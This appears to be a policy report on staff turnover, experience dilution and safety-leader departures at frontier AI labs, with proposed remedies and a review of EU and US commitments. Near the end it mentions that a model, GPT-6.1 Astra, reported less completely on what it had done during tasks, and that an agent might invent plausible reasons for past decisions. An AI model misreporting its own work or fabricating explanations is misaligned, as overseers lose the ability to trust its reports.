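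Strong routines can catch a newcomer's mistakes before they do harm. Garcia thought the two teams at Kennedy caught each other's mistakes in this way. But the phone factory had strict tests and standardised work, and its products still became less reliable when people left, because the tests could not detect the flaws that mattered.

Labs could face several of these dangers at once, since few people understand some of their hardest safety questions and the disasters they fear have never happened. Routine testing is less exposed because colleagues can take it over more easily.

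The figures in the table are also too optimistic when people leave for the same reason. A decision that makes one expert resign may make others resign too, and a rival may hire a whole team. If the only two people who understand a problem always leave together, the organisation is no better protected than if only one person understood it.

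## Turnover, growth and lost experience in AI lab safety teams

No frontier lab publishes its safety team's attrition rate. Outsiders have to rely on the career histories that staff post online, which cover all of a lab's employees or researchers, and on news reports about the few people who lead safety work.

### Who stays for two years

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million careers, published the best-known retention figures. Of the people who had joined Anthropic at least two years earlier, 80% were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of its remaining recruits each year and OpenAI about 18%.

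The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, so someone who leaves a lab but takes six months to update their profile still counts as an employee for those months. SignalFire doesn't say how many people each percentage covers. Anthropic had existed only since 2021, so relatively few people can have joined early enough to count. Its two-point lead over DeepMind may therefore mean nothing, but the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to dismiss. Meta's figure covers the entire company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI staff separately, and SignalFire left out xAI as too new.

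Long hours can't easily explain that gap. The BBC heard that sprints at both companies could exceed 90 hours a week, yet Anthropic had the best retention of the four. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, including researchers' autonomy and flexible working options. Valuable shares may have mattered as much.

Long hours may still drive some people away from Anthropic, which might have kept 85% of its recruits instead of 80% if the hours had been shorter. The retention figures also cover 2023 and 2024, while most of the reports about hours are more recent. And a high average can hide higher attrition in some groups. If a tenth of Anthropic's recruits were caregivers and only 60% of them stayed for two years, 82% retention among everyone else would still give an overall figure of about 80%.

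### Hires per departure

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures for 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, which the British company Zeki Data compiled from public information in August 2026. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind hired about 12 for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

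These ratios depend on hiring as well as departures, so they are not attrition rates. A lab that loses 100 researchers a year and hires 1,200 has a ratio of 12. If it cuts hiring to 200 and still loses 100, the ratio falls to 2. DeepMind's latest ratio covers a quarter that hadn't ended when Zeki compiled the data, while the other labs' ratios cover a whole year. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so its figures would not include the departure of a head of safety.

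Zeki also estimates that research and engineering staff have grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Together with the hiring ratios, these rates give a rough idea of how many people leave.

### How growth dilutes experience

Let g be a lab's yearly growth, r the number of people it hires for each departure, and x the number who leave, with g and x as shares of the staff at the start of the year. The lab hires rx people and loses x, so it grows by rx − x. Setting that equal to g gives

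x = g ÷ (r − 1)

For OpenAI this is 0.97 ÷ 4.7, or about 21%. For Anthropic it is 1.52 ÷ 21, or about 7%. If everyone who leaves was already there at the start of the year, the share of staff who have at least a year's service at the end is

(1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)

The table applies both formulas to a lab that starts the year with 1,000 researchers.

| | At OpenAI's rates | At Anthropic's rates |
|---|---|---|
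| Leave during the year | 206 | 72 |
| Join during the year | 1,176 | 1,592 |
| Staff at the end | 1,970 | 2,520 |
| Staff with at least a year's service | 794 (40%) | 928 (37%) |

Anthropic loses people at about a third of OpenAI's rate but ends the year with a slightly smaller share of experienced staff, because it grows faster. This is experience dilution, a fall in the share of experienced staff caused by rapid hiring, which can happen even if nobody leaves. If OpenAI had lost nobody and still reached the same size, 51% of its researchers would have been there at least a year, instead of 40%. At Anthropic the share would have risen only from 37% to 40%. Halving the growth rate, with the same number of departures, would have raised the share to about 53% at both labs.

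The growth rates are averages since 2022, while the hiring ratios are for 2025, and companies often grow more slowly as they get bigger. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 50% in 2025, the same ratio implies that 11% left and that 60% of the staff at the end of the year had been there for at least twelve months. Some of the people who left must have joined during the year. If all of them had, OpenAI's share of experienced staff would be 51%.

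SignalFire's data provide a rough check on the table. As a share of the average number of staff over the year, which is how employers usually state it, the table implies attrition of about 14% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. SignalFire's retention figures, which cover earlier years and all kinds of staff, imply 18% and 11%. The levels differ, but Anthropic's attrition is well below OpenAI's in both sources. Dilution across OpenAI as a whole may have been even stronger than the table implies, since Calvin French-Owen was among its longest-serving 30% after about 13 months.

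DeepMind recently hired two people for each one who left, so it lost staff at the same rate as it grew. If it was still growing by 27% a year, it was also losing 27% of its researchers a year, a higher rate than OpenAI's. But 57% of its researchers would have had at least a year's service, so although DeepMind is struggling to keep its people, its staff may be more experienced than those of the two labs recruiting from it.

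### Veterans and newcomers on a safety team

These figures cover all research and engineering staff, and safety teams may differ. A safety team of 100 people that changed at OpenAI's rates would have 197 members after a year, including 79 of the original 100. At Anthropic's rates, it would have 252, including 93 of the original 100.

For some kinds of knowledge, the number of veterans matters more than their share of the team. If a reviewer needs to know why the lab chose a particular threshold, one colleague who remembers is enough, and the team with 93 veterans is more likely to have one. But veterans also have to train newcomers and check their work, and that team has 1.7 newcomers for each veteran, compared with 1.5 on the other team.

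An experienced team member who spends half the week answering new hires' questions has less time for testing, unless they work longer. Rapid hiring can therefore lengthen the hours of the people a safety team most needs to keep, at least until the new hires can share the work.

Some newcomers to a lab are already experienced. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reports. Someone who moves between labs knows little about the new employer's past decisions but may know a lot about how models can mislead their testers. The dilution calculation does not distinguish that person from a new graduate.

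### Departures from OpenAI's AGI safety group

Estimated turnover among OpenAI's researchers, 21% a year, gives a baseline for judging whether its safety staff left unusually fast in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left by that August. Fortune (2024) names eight who left, including co-founder John Schulman. At 21% a year, a group of 30 would lose about six people in a whole year, and if people left independently, the chance of losing 14 or more would be well under 1%.

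This is among the best available evidence that some groups of staff left a lab at higher rates than others, although it relies on one former employee's count and on a rate estimated mainly from 2025 data. Kokotajlo did not cite long hours as a reason for the departures.

### Changes among OpenAI's safety leaders

Journalists have followed OpenAI's safety leaders more closely than those of any other lab. The table lists seven people who gave up senior safety roles at OpenAI or left the company between 2024 and 2026.

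| Person | Safety role at OpenAI | Left role or company | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | July 2024 | Moved to AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | November 2024 | Left, but returned in 2026 to lead research |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Around March 2025 | Moved to healthcare at OpenAI |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Chair of the Safety Advisory Group in 2025 | July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
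| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | By August 2026 | Unclear |
| David Robinson | Led work on safety reports | October 2026 | Left OpenAI |

Mądry's and Candela's moves were reorganisation, and the four departures were attrition. A successor can still ask someone who has moved within the lab why the team did something, but after a resignation the successor depends on written records and the goodwill of someone who may now work for a competitor.

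### The heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. OpenAI set it up in late 2023, and none of the three people in the table led it for a full year.

Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first of them. Safety remained a related part of his job after OpenAI reassigned him, according to Fortune (2025), so his knowledge was still available. But the team may have lost authority, because a new head who has read all the old test results may still be unable to delay a launch. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

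Candela changed jobs about three weeks before OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which he had been closely involved in preparing. The people who first applied the new rules worked under other leaders, although OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in some capacity.

The new version also dropped a promise to test models that OpenAI had trained further to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler pointed this out publicly after leaving the company. People inside OpenAI may have known, but outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if someone remembers it and is free to talk. Adler's departure did not erase his knowledge of the promise or stop him from discussing it.

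OpenAI did not immediately appoint another head. It divided the team's work among several groups and put decisions about safeguards under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired. She had been at OpenAI for five years. The chair was to change every year, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that this would combine "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives. Rotation preserves knowledge if former chairs are still available to advise new ones. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

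OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in December 2025 and hired Scandinaro two months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that he had worked on safety at Anthropic. He therefore probably knew things about testing models that nobody promoted from within would have known. But he had only about six months in the post, which gave him little time to learn why his predecessors had made their decisions.

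### The disputed break-up of July 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

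Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) accepted the denial and apologised for its earlier article, adding that the only change was understood to be that Scandinaro had lost the top post. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Much of the dispute is about whether people working on separate subjects under Jain are still a team. Nobody appears to have lost their job, so this was a reorganisation on either account.

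Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. If so, the knowledge most at risk of being lost is how dangers combine. A cyber specialist might notice that a model has become much better at working alone for days. This would matter to a biology specialist, because the same model might guide someone through a long laboratory project. A head of Preparedness could make that connection as part of the job. Jain can make it too, but also has to oversee the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

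The arrangement also has advantages. Specialists may understand their own tests better than a general team would, and a company is less likely to lose three research leaders at once than to lose a single head.

Knowledge can also fail to reach the right people even when nobody has left. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, or whether anyone had done it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), warning signs that one internal team saw in May 2026 were not apparent to the leaders who responded to a security incident in July. This communication failure has not been shown to be linked to turnover.

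### Heidecke and the other departures that summer

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work included the Preparedness evaluations. He would therefore have been an obvious person to consult about them once Scandinaro was no longer head, but OpenAI changed the leaders of both groups within weeks of each other.

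Joshua Achiam, who had spent nine years researching safety at OpenAI, also announced in July that he was leaving. Achiam, Heidecke and Agarwal together had about twenty years' experience at the company. OpenAI's board committee on safety had similar turnover earlier. Obsolete lists five senior staff among the committee's original members in May 2024. Eleven months later, only two of them still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

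Jain's promotion probably limited the damage, since Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the executive now in charge of both research and safety, had been its head of alignment. In late September OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety tests, so its safety staff could still find serious problems and stop a release. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether more experienced reviewers would have found something else.

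In a memo that Zeff reported for WIRED, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. The merger of research and safety might help knowledge spread, because reviewers who work alongside researchers can learn about a model's weaknesses before formal testing starts. But reviewers may also find it harder to object to a launch when their own boss is responsible for the research. Stan notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. After each change, staff have to work out again who needs to hear about a worrying result.

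Some reorganisations may eventually cause people to leave. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven members to other groups. Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist before leaving the company. Miles Brundage of the AGI readiness team resigned first, in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company then disbanded his team. Counting only resignations would miss the period when Achiam no longer had a team but still worked at OpenAI.

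None of these accounts gives long hours as the reason for a change. Long hours may still have contributed, but OpenAI's decisions about how to organise safety explain much of the turnover in these posts.

### Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Explaining his resignation in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough for such capable AI.

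Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but he thought rushing from one launch to the next kept the company from taking enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted labs to plan slowly and carefully, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

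Robinson objected to the pace of launches rather than to long hours themselves. His resignation is therefore better evidence that safety staff leave over hurried launches than that they leave over long hours.

Much of what Robinson knew is already in writing, in twelve reports published over three and a half years, or about one every 15 weeks. His successor can read what OpenAI disclosed about each model and follow the same format. But the published reports probably leave out much of the argument behind them.

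Someone who has worked on a dozen reports may notice gradual changes, such as a test that disappeared two launches ago or a warning that has become milder each time. A newcomer could find them by comparing old reports, but would first have to suspect they were there, probably with another launch approaching.

The layers of backup that Robinson recommends would also protect a lab from the effects of turnover, because if one person who checks a conclusion left, others could still check it.

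### Records at other labs

Anthropic has also lost well-known safety staff. Mrinank Sharma left in February 2026 and wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). Scandinaro moved to OpenAI that month, and Joe Benton later went to METR. But Zeki's figures imply attrition of 7% a year, at which a safety team of 100 would lose seven people in an ordinary year. A few prominent departures therefore don't show that safety staff leave Anthropic faster than other employees.

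The most detailed record of turnover at DeepMind covers scientists who worked on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein shapes. The 2021 paper on it has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left, according to Zeki. That is about 11% a year over five years, close to the 12% implied by SignalFire's data. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors during the previous year, some to its Gemini models and others to subjects such as nuclear fusion. Reorganisation may therefore have dispersed the team's knowledge more in one year than departures had in several.

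Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the recent departures were due to large offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. They did not give long hours as a reason. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then found themselves building products for Google.

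Zeki also found that language and multimodal specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months but 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind could still have gained more of these specialists than it lost, although Nolan calls this a net loss. If it hired two people for every one who left, it hired about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. These percentages don't show whether the new specialists know as much as those they replaced.

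In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations. Kavukcuoglu was already the lab's chief technology officer, so this was another internal handover. It affected the lab's leadership as a whole. The public history of DeepMind's safety leaders seems to be less detailed than that of OpenAI's.

Even less is public about safety teams at Meta and xAI. Meta's hiring ratio covers all kinds of researchers and engineers, and its 64% retention covers the whole company. Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, but founders do not necessarily review models. OpenAI's record may look the most turbulent partly because reporters have watched it most closely. Labs that employ few safety staff will also have fewer safety resignations.

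## Ways to measure and reduce the loss

A frontier lab probably already has most of the records it needs to check whether long hours are changing its safety team, since payroll and personnel files show who joined, who left and when. But an employer has no ordinary reason to collect other useful figures, such as how many people can explain a safety threshold.

### Figures to collect

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
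|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by each team, including the longest weeks | Whether reviewers work under a long-hours norm | Staff may under-report if long hours embarrass their managers |
| Yearly departures from safety and other teams, split by caregiving, age and length of service | Whether some groups leave faster | Rates in small teams jump around by chance |
| Length of service in safety roles | Experience dilution | It leaves out experience gained at other labs |
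| Share of parents still at work a year after their leave ended | Whether parents can keep up the hours | Some may have moved to an easier job at the same lab |
| Reasons for leaving, collected by an outsider | The part played by hours, pay and distrust | People may not know what tipped the balance |
| Number of people who can explain each threshold | How close the lab is to losing that knowledge | People may overrate what they remember |

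An auditor would have to test people to count how many can explain a threshold. The auditor could ask reviewers separately why the lab chose that level, what alternatives it rejected and what result would justify a change, then compare their answers. A newcomer could try to answer the same questions using only the lab's documents. If three veterans can answer but the newcomer can't, the lab depends on those three people to explain the threshold.

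A lab could also measure the quality of its reviews by hiding a flaw in an old test report, such as a run in which the model had too little time, and counting how many reviewers notice. Comparing veterans with newcomers would show how much experience helps.

Most safety teams are too small for one year's departures to mean much. If a team has 30 caregivers and an average of 10% leave each year, it loses three a year, and at 20% it loses six. But even at the 10% rate, six or more will leave in about 7% of years by chance. With 150 caregivers across five labs, the same doubling would mean 30 departures instead of 15, and chance would produce that many in less than one year in a thousand. Labs would learn much more by pooling their figures, perhaps through an outside body that kept each lab's numbers confidential.

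Outside auditors could help measure the loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors read a lab's governance records, interview its staff and periodically examine its safety culture. It defines four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them. That would be a weakness here, because a lab could hide high attrition by the way it defines "safety staff".

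### Separating hours from pay, distrust and poaching

Even complete figures on departures wouldn't show why people left. A reviewer who works 80 hours a week, distrusts the lab's leaders and has an offer from a rival could resign for any or all of these reasons.

A lab could learn more about how hours affect departures by shortening some teams' weeks before others'. If it can cut the week from 70 hours to 50 for only half its teams this year, it could draw lots to decide which go first. A rival's recruiting drive or a scandal about the leadership would then affect both halves about equally. If 20% of staff on the waiting teams leave the lab during the year, compared with 12% on the other teams, the shorter week probably explains most of the difference.

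Researchers should draw lots to decide which teams get a shorter week, because managers would otherwise cut the hours of the most exhausted teams first. Attrition in those teams might have fallen anyway once the people closest to quitting had left. Researchers should also track the people who were on each team at the start, since anyone who wants a shorter week will try to move to a team that has one.

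Such a trial would need about 330 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 12%. Few labs are likely to have that many safety reviewers, so the trial would have to include other engineers or cover several labs.

If a lab won't choose at random which teams get a lighter workload, researchers can compare how attrition changes in teams whose workload drops and in the rest. Suppose it falls from 22% to 14% in the first group and from 18% to 15% in the second. The estimated effect of the lighter workload is the difference between the two falls, which is five percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if nothing else that affects attrition changed differently between the groups. OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra would be a poor test, for example, because it may have lightened some teams' work but may also have increased their trust in the company.

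Exit interviewers could also ask former staff to choose between imaginary jobs. One might offer $1.5 million for 75 hours a week under leaders who have delayed a launch for safety reasons, and another $1 million for 50 hours under leaders who never have. From enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how much pay people would give up for a shorter week and how much for leaders they trust. But the choices don't affect anyone's actual pay, so people may exaggerate how little they care about money.

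To find out whether cautious people leave faster, someone would have to measure their caution before they left. An outside researcher could ask reviewers which of several hypothetical models they would release, keep their names from the employer, and later check who resigned. The survey couldn't be fully anonymous, because the researcher would need to match answers to departures.

### Shorter weeks, shared posts and leave

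The most direct way to keep people who can't work 70-hour weeks is to stop requiring them. The law makes some safety-critical employers limit hours. American rules for nuclear power plants restrict operators and certain other staff to 16 hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, with few exceptions. The 80-hour weekly cap on medical residents suggests that even a loose limit can change who applies.

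Shorter weeks require more reviewers. A hundred reviewers working 70 hours each provide 7,000 hours a week. If each worked 50 hours and spent five on handovers, the lab would need 156 reviewers for the same total. At $1 million per reviewer, the extra 56 would cost $56 million a year.

That may overstate the cost, because the last hours of a long week can add little output. The economist John Pencavel found that British munitions workers in the First World War produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. If the same were true of reviewers, the lab would need only about 25 extra people. But judging test results is very different from making shells, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for reviewers.

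Finding the people may be harder than paying them. If the lab hired all 56 at once, newcomers would make up 36% of the team, and the veterans would have to train them. A lab that wants to protect its institutional memory should therefore hire first and shorten the week later, although the veterans will have to keep working long hours until then.

Shared posts could suit people who want to work fewer than 50 hours a week, but the two people in a post need to share its authority too. A reviewer who works from Monday to Wednesday can't object to a launch that executives approve on Thursday night. Either person should be able to hold a launch until the other has returned and read the evidence, though this will sometimes delay it by several days.

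Some evidence suggests that longer parental leave helps keep mothers in their jobs. Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, wrote in 2014 that the rate at which new mothers left Google fell by half after the company extended paid maternity leave from 12 weeks to 18. The figure is Google's own and has no comparison group. Leave can't help much if parents return to a job with 90-hour sprints.

Protected leave requires someone to cover the absent person's work. Lilian Weng felt guilty about resting while her colleagues rushed to finish a model. A better leave policy alone would not have removed that guilt, but a named deputy who could do her work might have. The deputy would need to know the work beforehand, which would also protect the lab from losing what she knew.

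### Records, handovers and second holders

Some people will leave whatever their hours, so a lab also has to preserve what they know. A useful decision record would include what the lab decided, which options it rejected, who disagreed and what evidence would change the decision. Writing one might take an hour or two, which is little time for a choice that affects every later model.

The bigger drawback of recording reasons is the legal risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewers who expect a court to read their doubts may not write them down, and the company's lawyers may prefer that they don't. To keep these records, a lab would have to decide that losing its reasons is worse than having to disclose them.

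The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30% after nine North American hospitals introduced a standard handover for junior doctors. The programme included training, a written summary and a fixed order for discussing each patient, and spoken handovers did not become noticeably longer. The study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the result. Doctors also hand over patients every day, while a head of safety may hand over their work only once. Labs could practise handovers by having reviewers swap subjects for a week.

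Having a second person who understands each key judgement helps most if the lab quickly replaces either one who leaves. At 20% annual attrition, the chance of losing both people within three years is 24% if nobody replaces the first to leave. If a replacement learns the subject within three months, the chance drops to about 6%.

This need not take much staff time. A lab with 40 key judgements and two holders for each would need about 16 handovers a year at that attrition rate. If each handover takes two weeks of two people's time, the total is 64 person-weeks a year, or less than one and a half full-time reviewers. The two holders should come from different teams in case a rival hires a whole team, although this won't help if both leave because they have lost faith in the lab's leaders.

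### Fixed procedures and independent approval

Procedures can make a review depend less on who takes part, as they seemed to in the shops whose managers enforced them. Studies of surgery suggest that their effect depends heavily on how an organisation adopts them. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths or complications at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. Perhaps many of the Ontario teams completed the checklist without changing how they worked.

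Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies could make the mistake of performing risk management as an end in itself. They describe how Boeing argued that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence to justify using it on the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in ways that pilots didn't know about. Fatal accidents followed. A lab could similarly apply an old test to a new model that behaves differently. Somebody has to know why the test was adequate before, so procedures can't fully replace experience.

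Requiring a second reviewer's independent approval gives a lab another chance to catch an error that the first reviewer misses. For example, if a veteran catches 70% of serious problems and a newcomer catches 50%, a lab that relies on one reviewer cuts its chance of catching a problem from 70% to 50% when it replaces a veteran with a newcomer. If it has two veterans who work independently, replacing one with a newcomer cuts the chance only from 91% to 85%. The benefit is smaller if both reviewers read the same draft report, because both are likely to miss anything the draft leaves out. Each may also take less care because the other is checking.

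Few labs promise much independent oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on external audit because it commits to one every year. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but 50% on the ability to challenge management, because the company's leaders can make decisions without the group.

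An approver also needs leaders who will act on a warning. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. Those concerns were in writing and the people who raised them worked at OpenAI, so better records and lower attrition would not have been enough.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles and rewards for habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". They base this on past disasters rather than trials, so nobody knows how much it would help. Critics will raise some false alarms, and a lab that rewards them must be willing to investigate those too. The researchers also list a permanent culture of rush as a hazard, and a team with no spare time can't investigate many alarms.

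### AI agents as institutional memory

An AI agent with access to a lab's files could preserve some of what people forget. It could search years of test results, messages and drafts to find out when a threshold changed and the reasons people gave. It could also compare a dozen safety reports and point out gradual changes that David Robinson's successor might otherwise need months to notice. Because a lab can run many copies of the agent, a resignation would not interrupt this work.

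The agent would miss anything that nobody wrote down. If the lab's leaders settled on a threshold during a walk, the files may contain the number but not the reasons for it. Recording every conversation would fill that gap but make people more guarded. Some of an experienced tester's skill, such as a sense that a result looks too clean, is also hard to put into words.

It would be more dangerous if an agent invented a plausible reason for a decision when the files gave none. A lab could test for this while the original decision-makers still work there. It could ask them and the agent separately about 50 old decisions, including some whose reasons nobody recorded, and count how often the agent answered "I don't know". Reviewers should also see the original document behind each answer.

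Reviewers might have to ask the agent about the model that runs it, or a closely related one. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done during a task, so a lab shouldn't assume that the agent would give a complete account of an earlier model's failures. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but that model would need access to the lab's secrets.

An agent also lacks a person's standing to object. It can flag a broken promise, but managers can change its instructions or switch it off. It can't back up its objection by threatening to join a rival, or by resigning and telling a newspaper why. If a lab replaced a veteran reviewer with an agent that had a complete record of what the reviewer knew, it might still lose the person most likely to stop a launch.

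Agents would therefore be most useful for saving reviewers time. A reviewer who now spends ten hours a week looking for old results could work a shorter week or run more tests. A lab under pressure might instead keep the hours the same and employ fewer reviewers.

### What the EU code requires

European rules cover several of these remedies. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models there, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

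The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testing teams must also have enough staff and time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. At 40 hours a week, that is 160 hours per tester. OpenAI reportedly squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week, which has only 168 hours in total. This minimum could do more than any other provision in the chapter to shorten testers' weeks, although a lab could still ask them to work 80 hours in each of the four weeks.

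The chapter also describes what qualifies someone to test models, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. It doesn't require experience at the lab itself, so a team whose members all joined last week could qualify, although the lab would have to give them past test results where appropriate.

The chapter is stronger on records. Before releasing a model, a company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. It must also keep track of its key decisions and store descriptions of its tests for at least ten years after the model goes on sale. At 20% annual attrition, only about 11% of the people who ran those tests would still be at the company ten years later. But the chapter doesn't specifically require a record of who disagreed.

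Companies must normally have outsiders test a model as well. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already judged safe and scores no higher on relevant tests. The exemption avoids repeating work, but companies that use it could make Boeing's mistake. The people best placed to spot a relevant difference are those who remember the earlier review.

The chapter's provision on risk culture is looser. Companies must promote a healthy risk culture, and possible signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. None of the listed signs concerns working hours or attrition. A survey of current staff would also miss anyone who left because they were uncomfortable raising concerns.

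Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which a reviewer could use to report a rushed or understaffed review.

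### The White House accord and the labs' own promises

American commitments are newer and much vaguer. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models and give the staff who oversee those models enough power to do so. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

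The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the six companies each promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor to check the safety of their models by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

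The published deadlines don't cover how many people a safety team needs, how long they should work or how experienced they should be. A company could probably satisfy the first promise by renaming a team it already has. The auditors could contribute more, particularly if they keep their own files on each lab's past decisions, because those files would remain when lab staff resign. But auditing to a lab's launch dates may exhaust the auditors' own staff, as testing apparently has at the UK's AI Security Institute.

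The auditors will also need people who understand labs, many of whom work at one. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for anyone who moves between a lab and an auditor, in either direction. This would make it harder for a lab to influence an audit by offering the auditor a job. It would also mean that auditors have to wait to use what former lab staff know, while models change every few months.

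The companies promise little about culture in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 a score of 10% or less for risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly because it promises regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for protecting people who speak up, and OpenAI scored 25%.

These scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do, so a company with cautious staff but a thin document would score badly. Anthropic's 50% for risk culture reflects compulsory training in information security, and xAI earned the same score partly by writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. An outsider could not learn from either statement how many reviewers had left or how many hours the rest were working.
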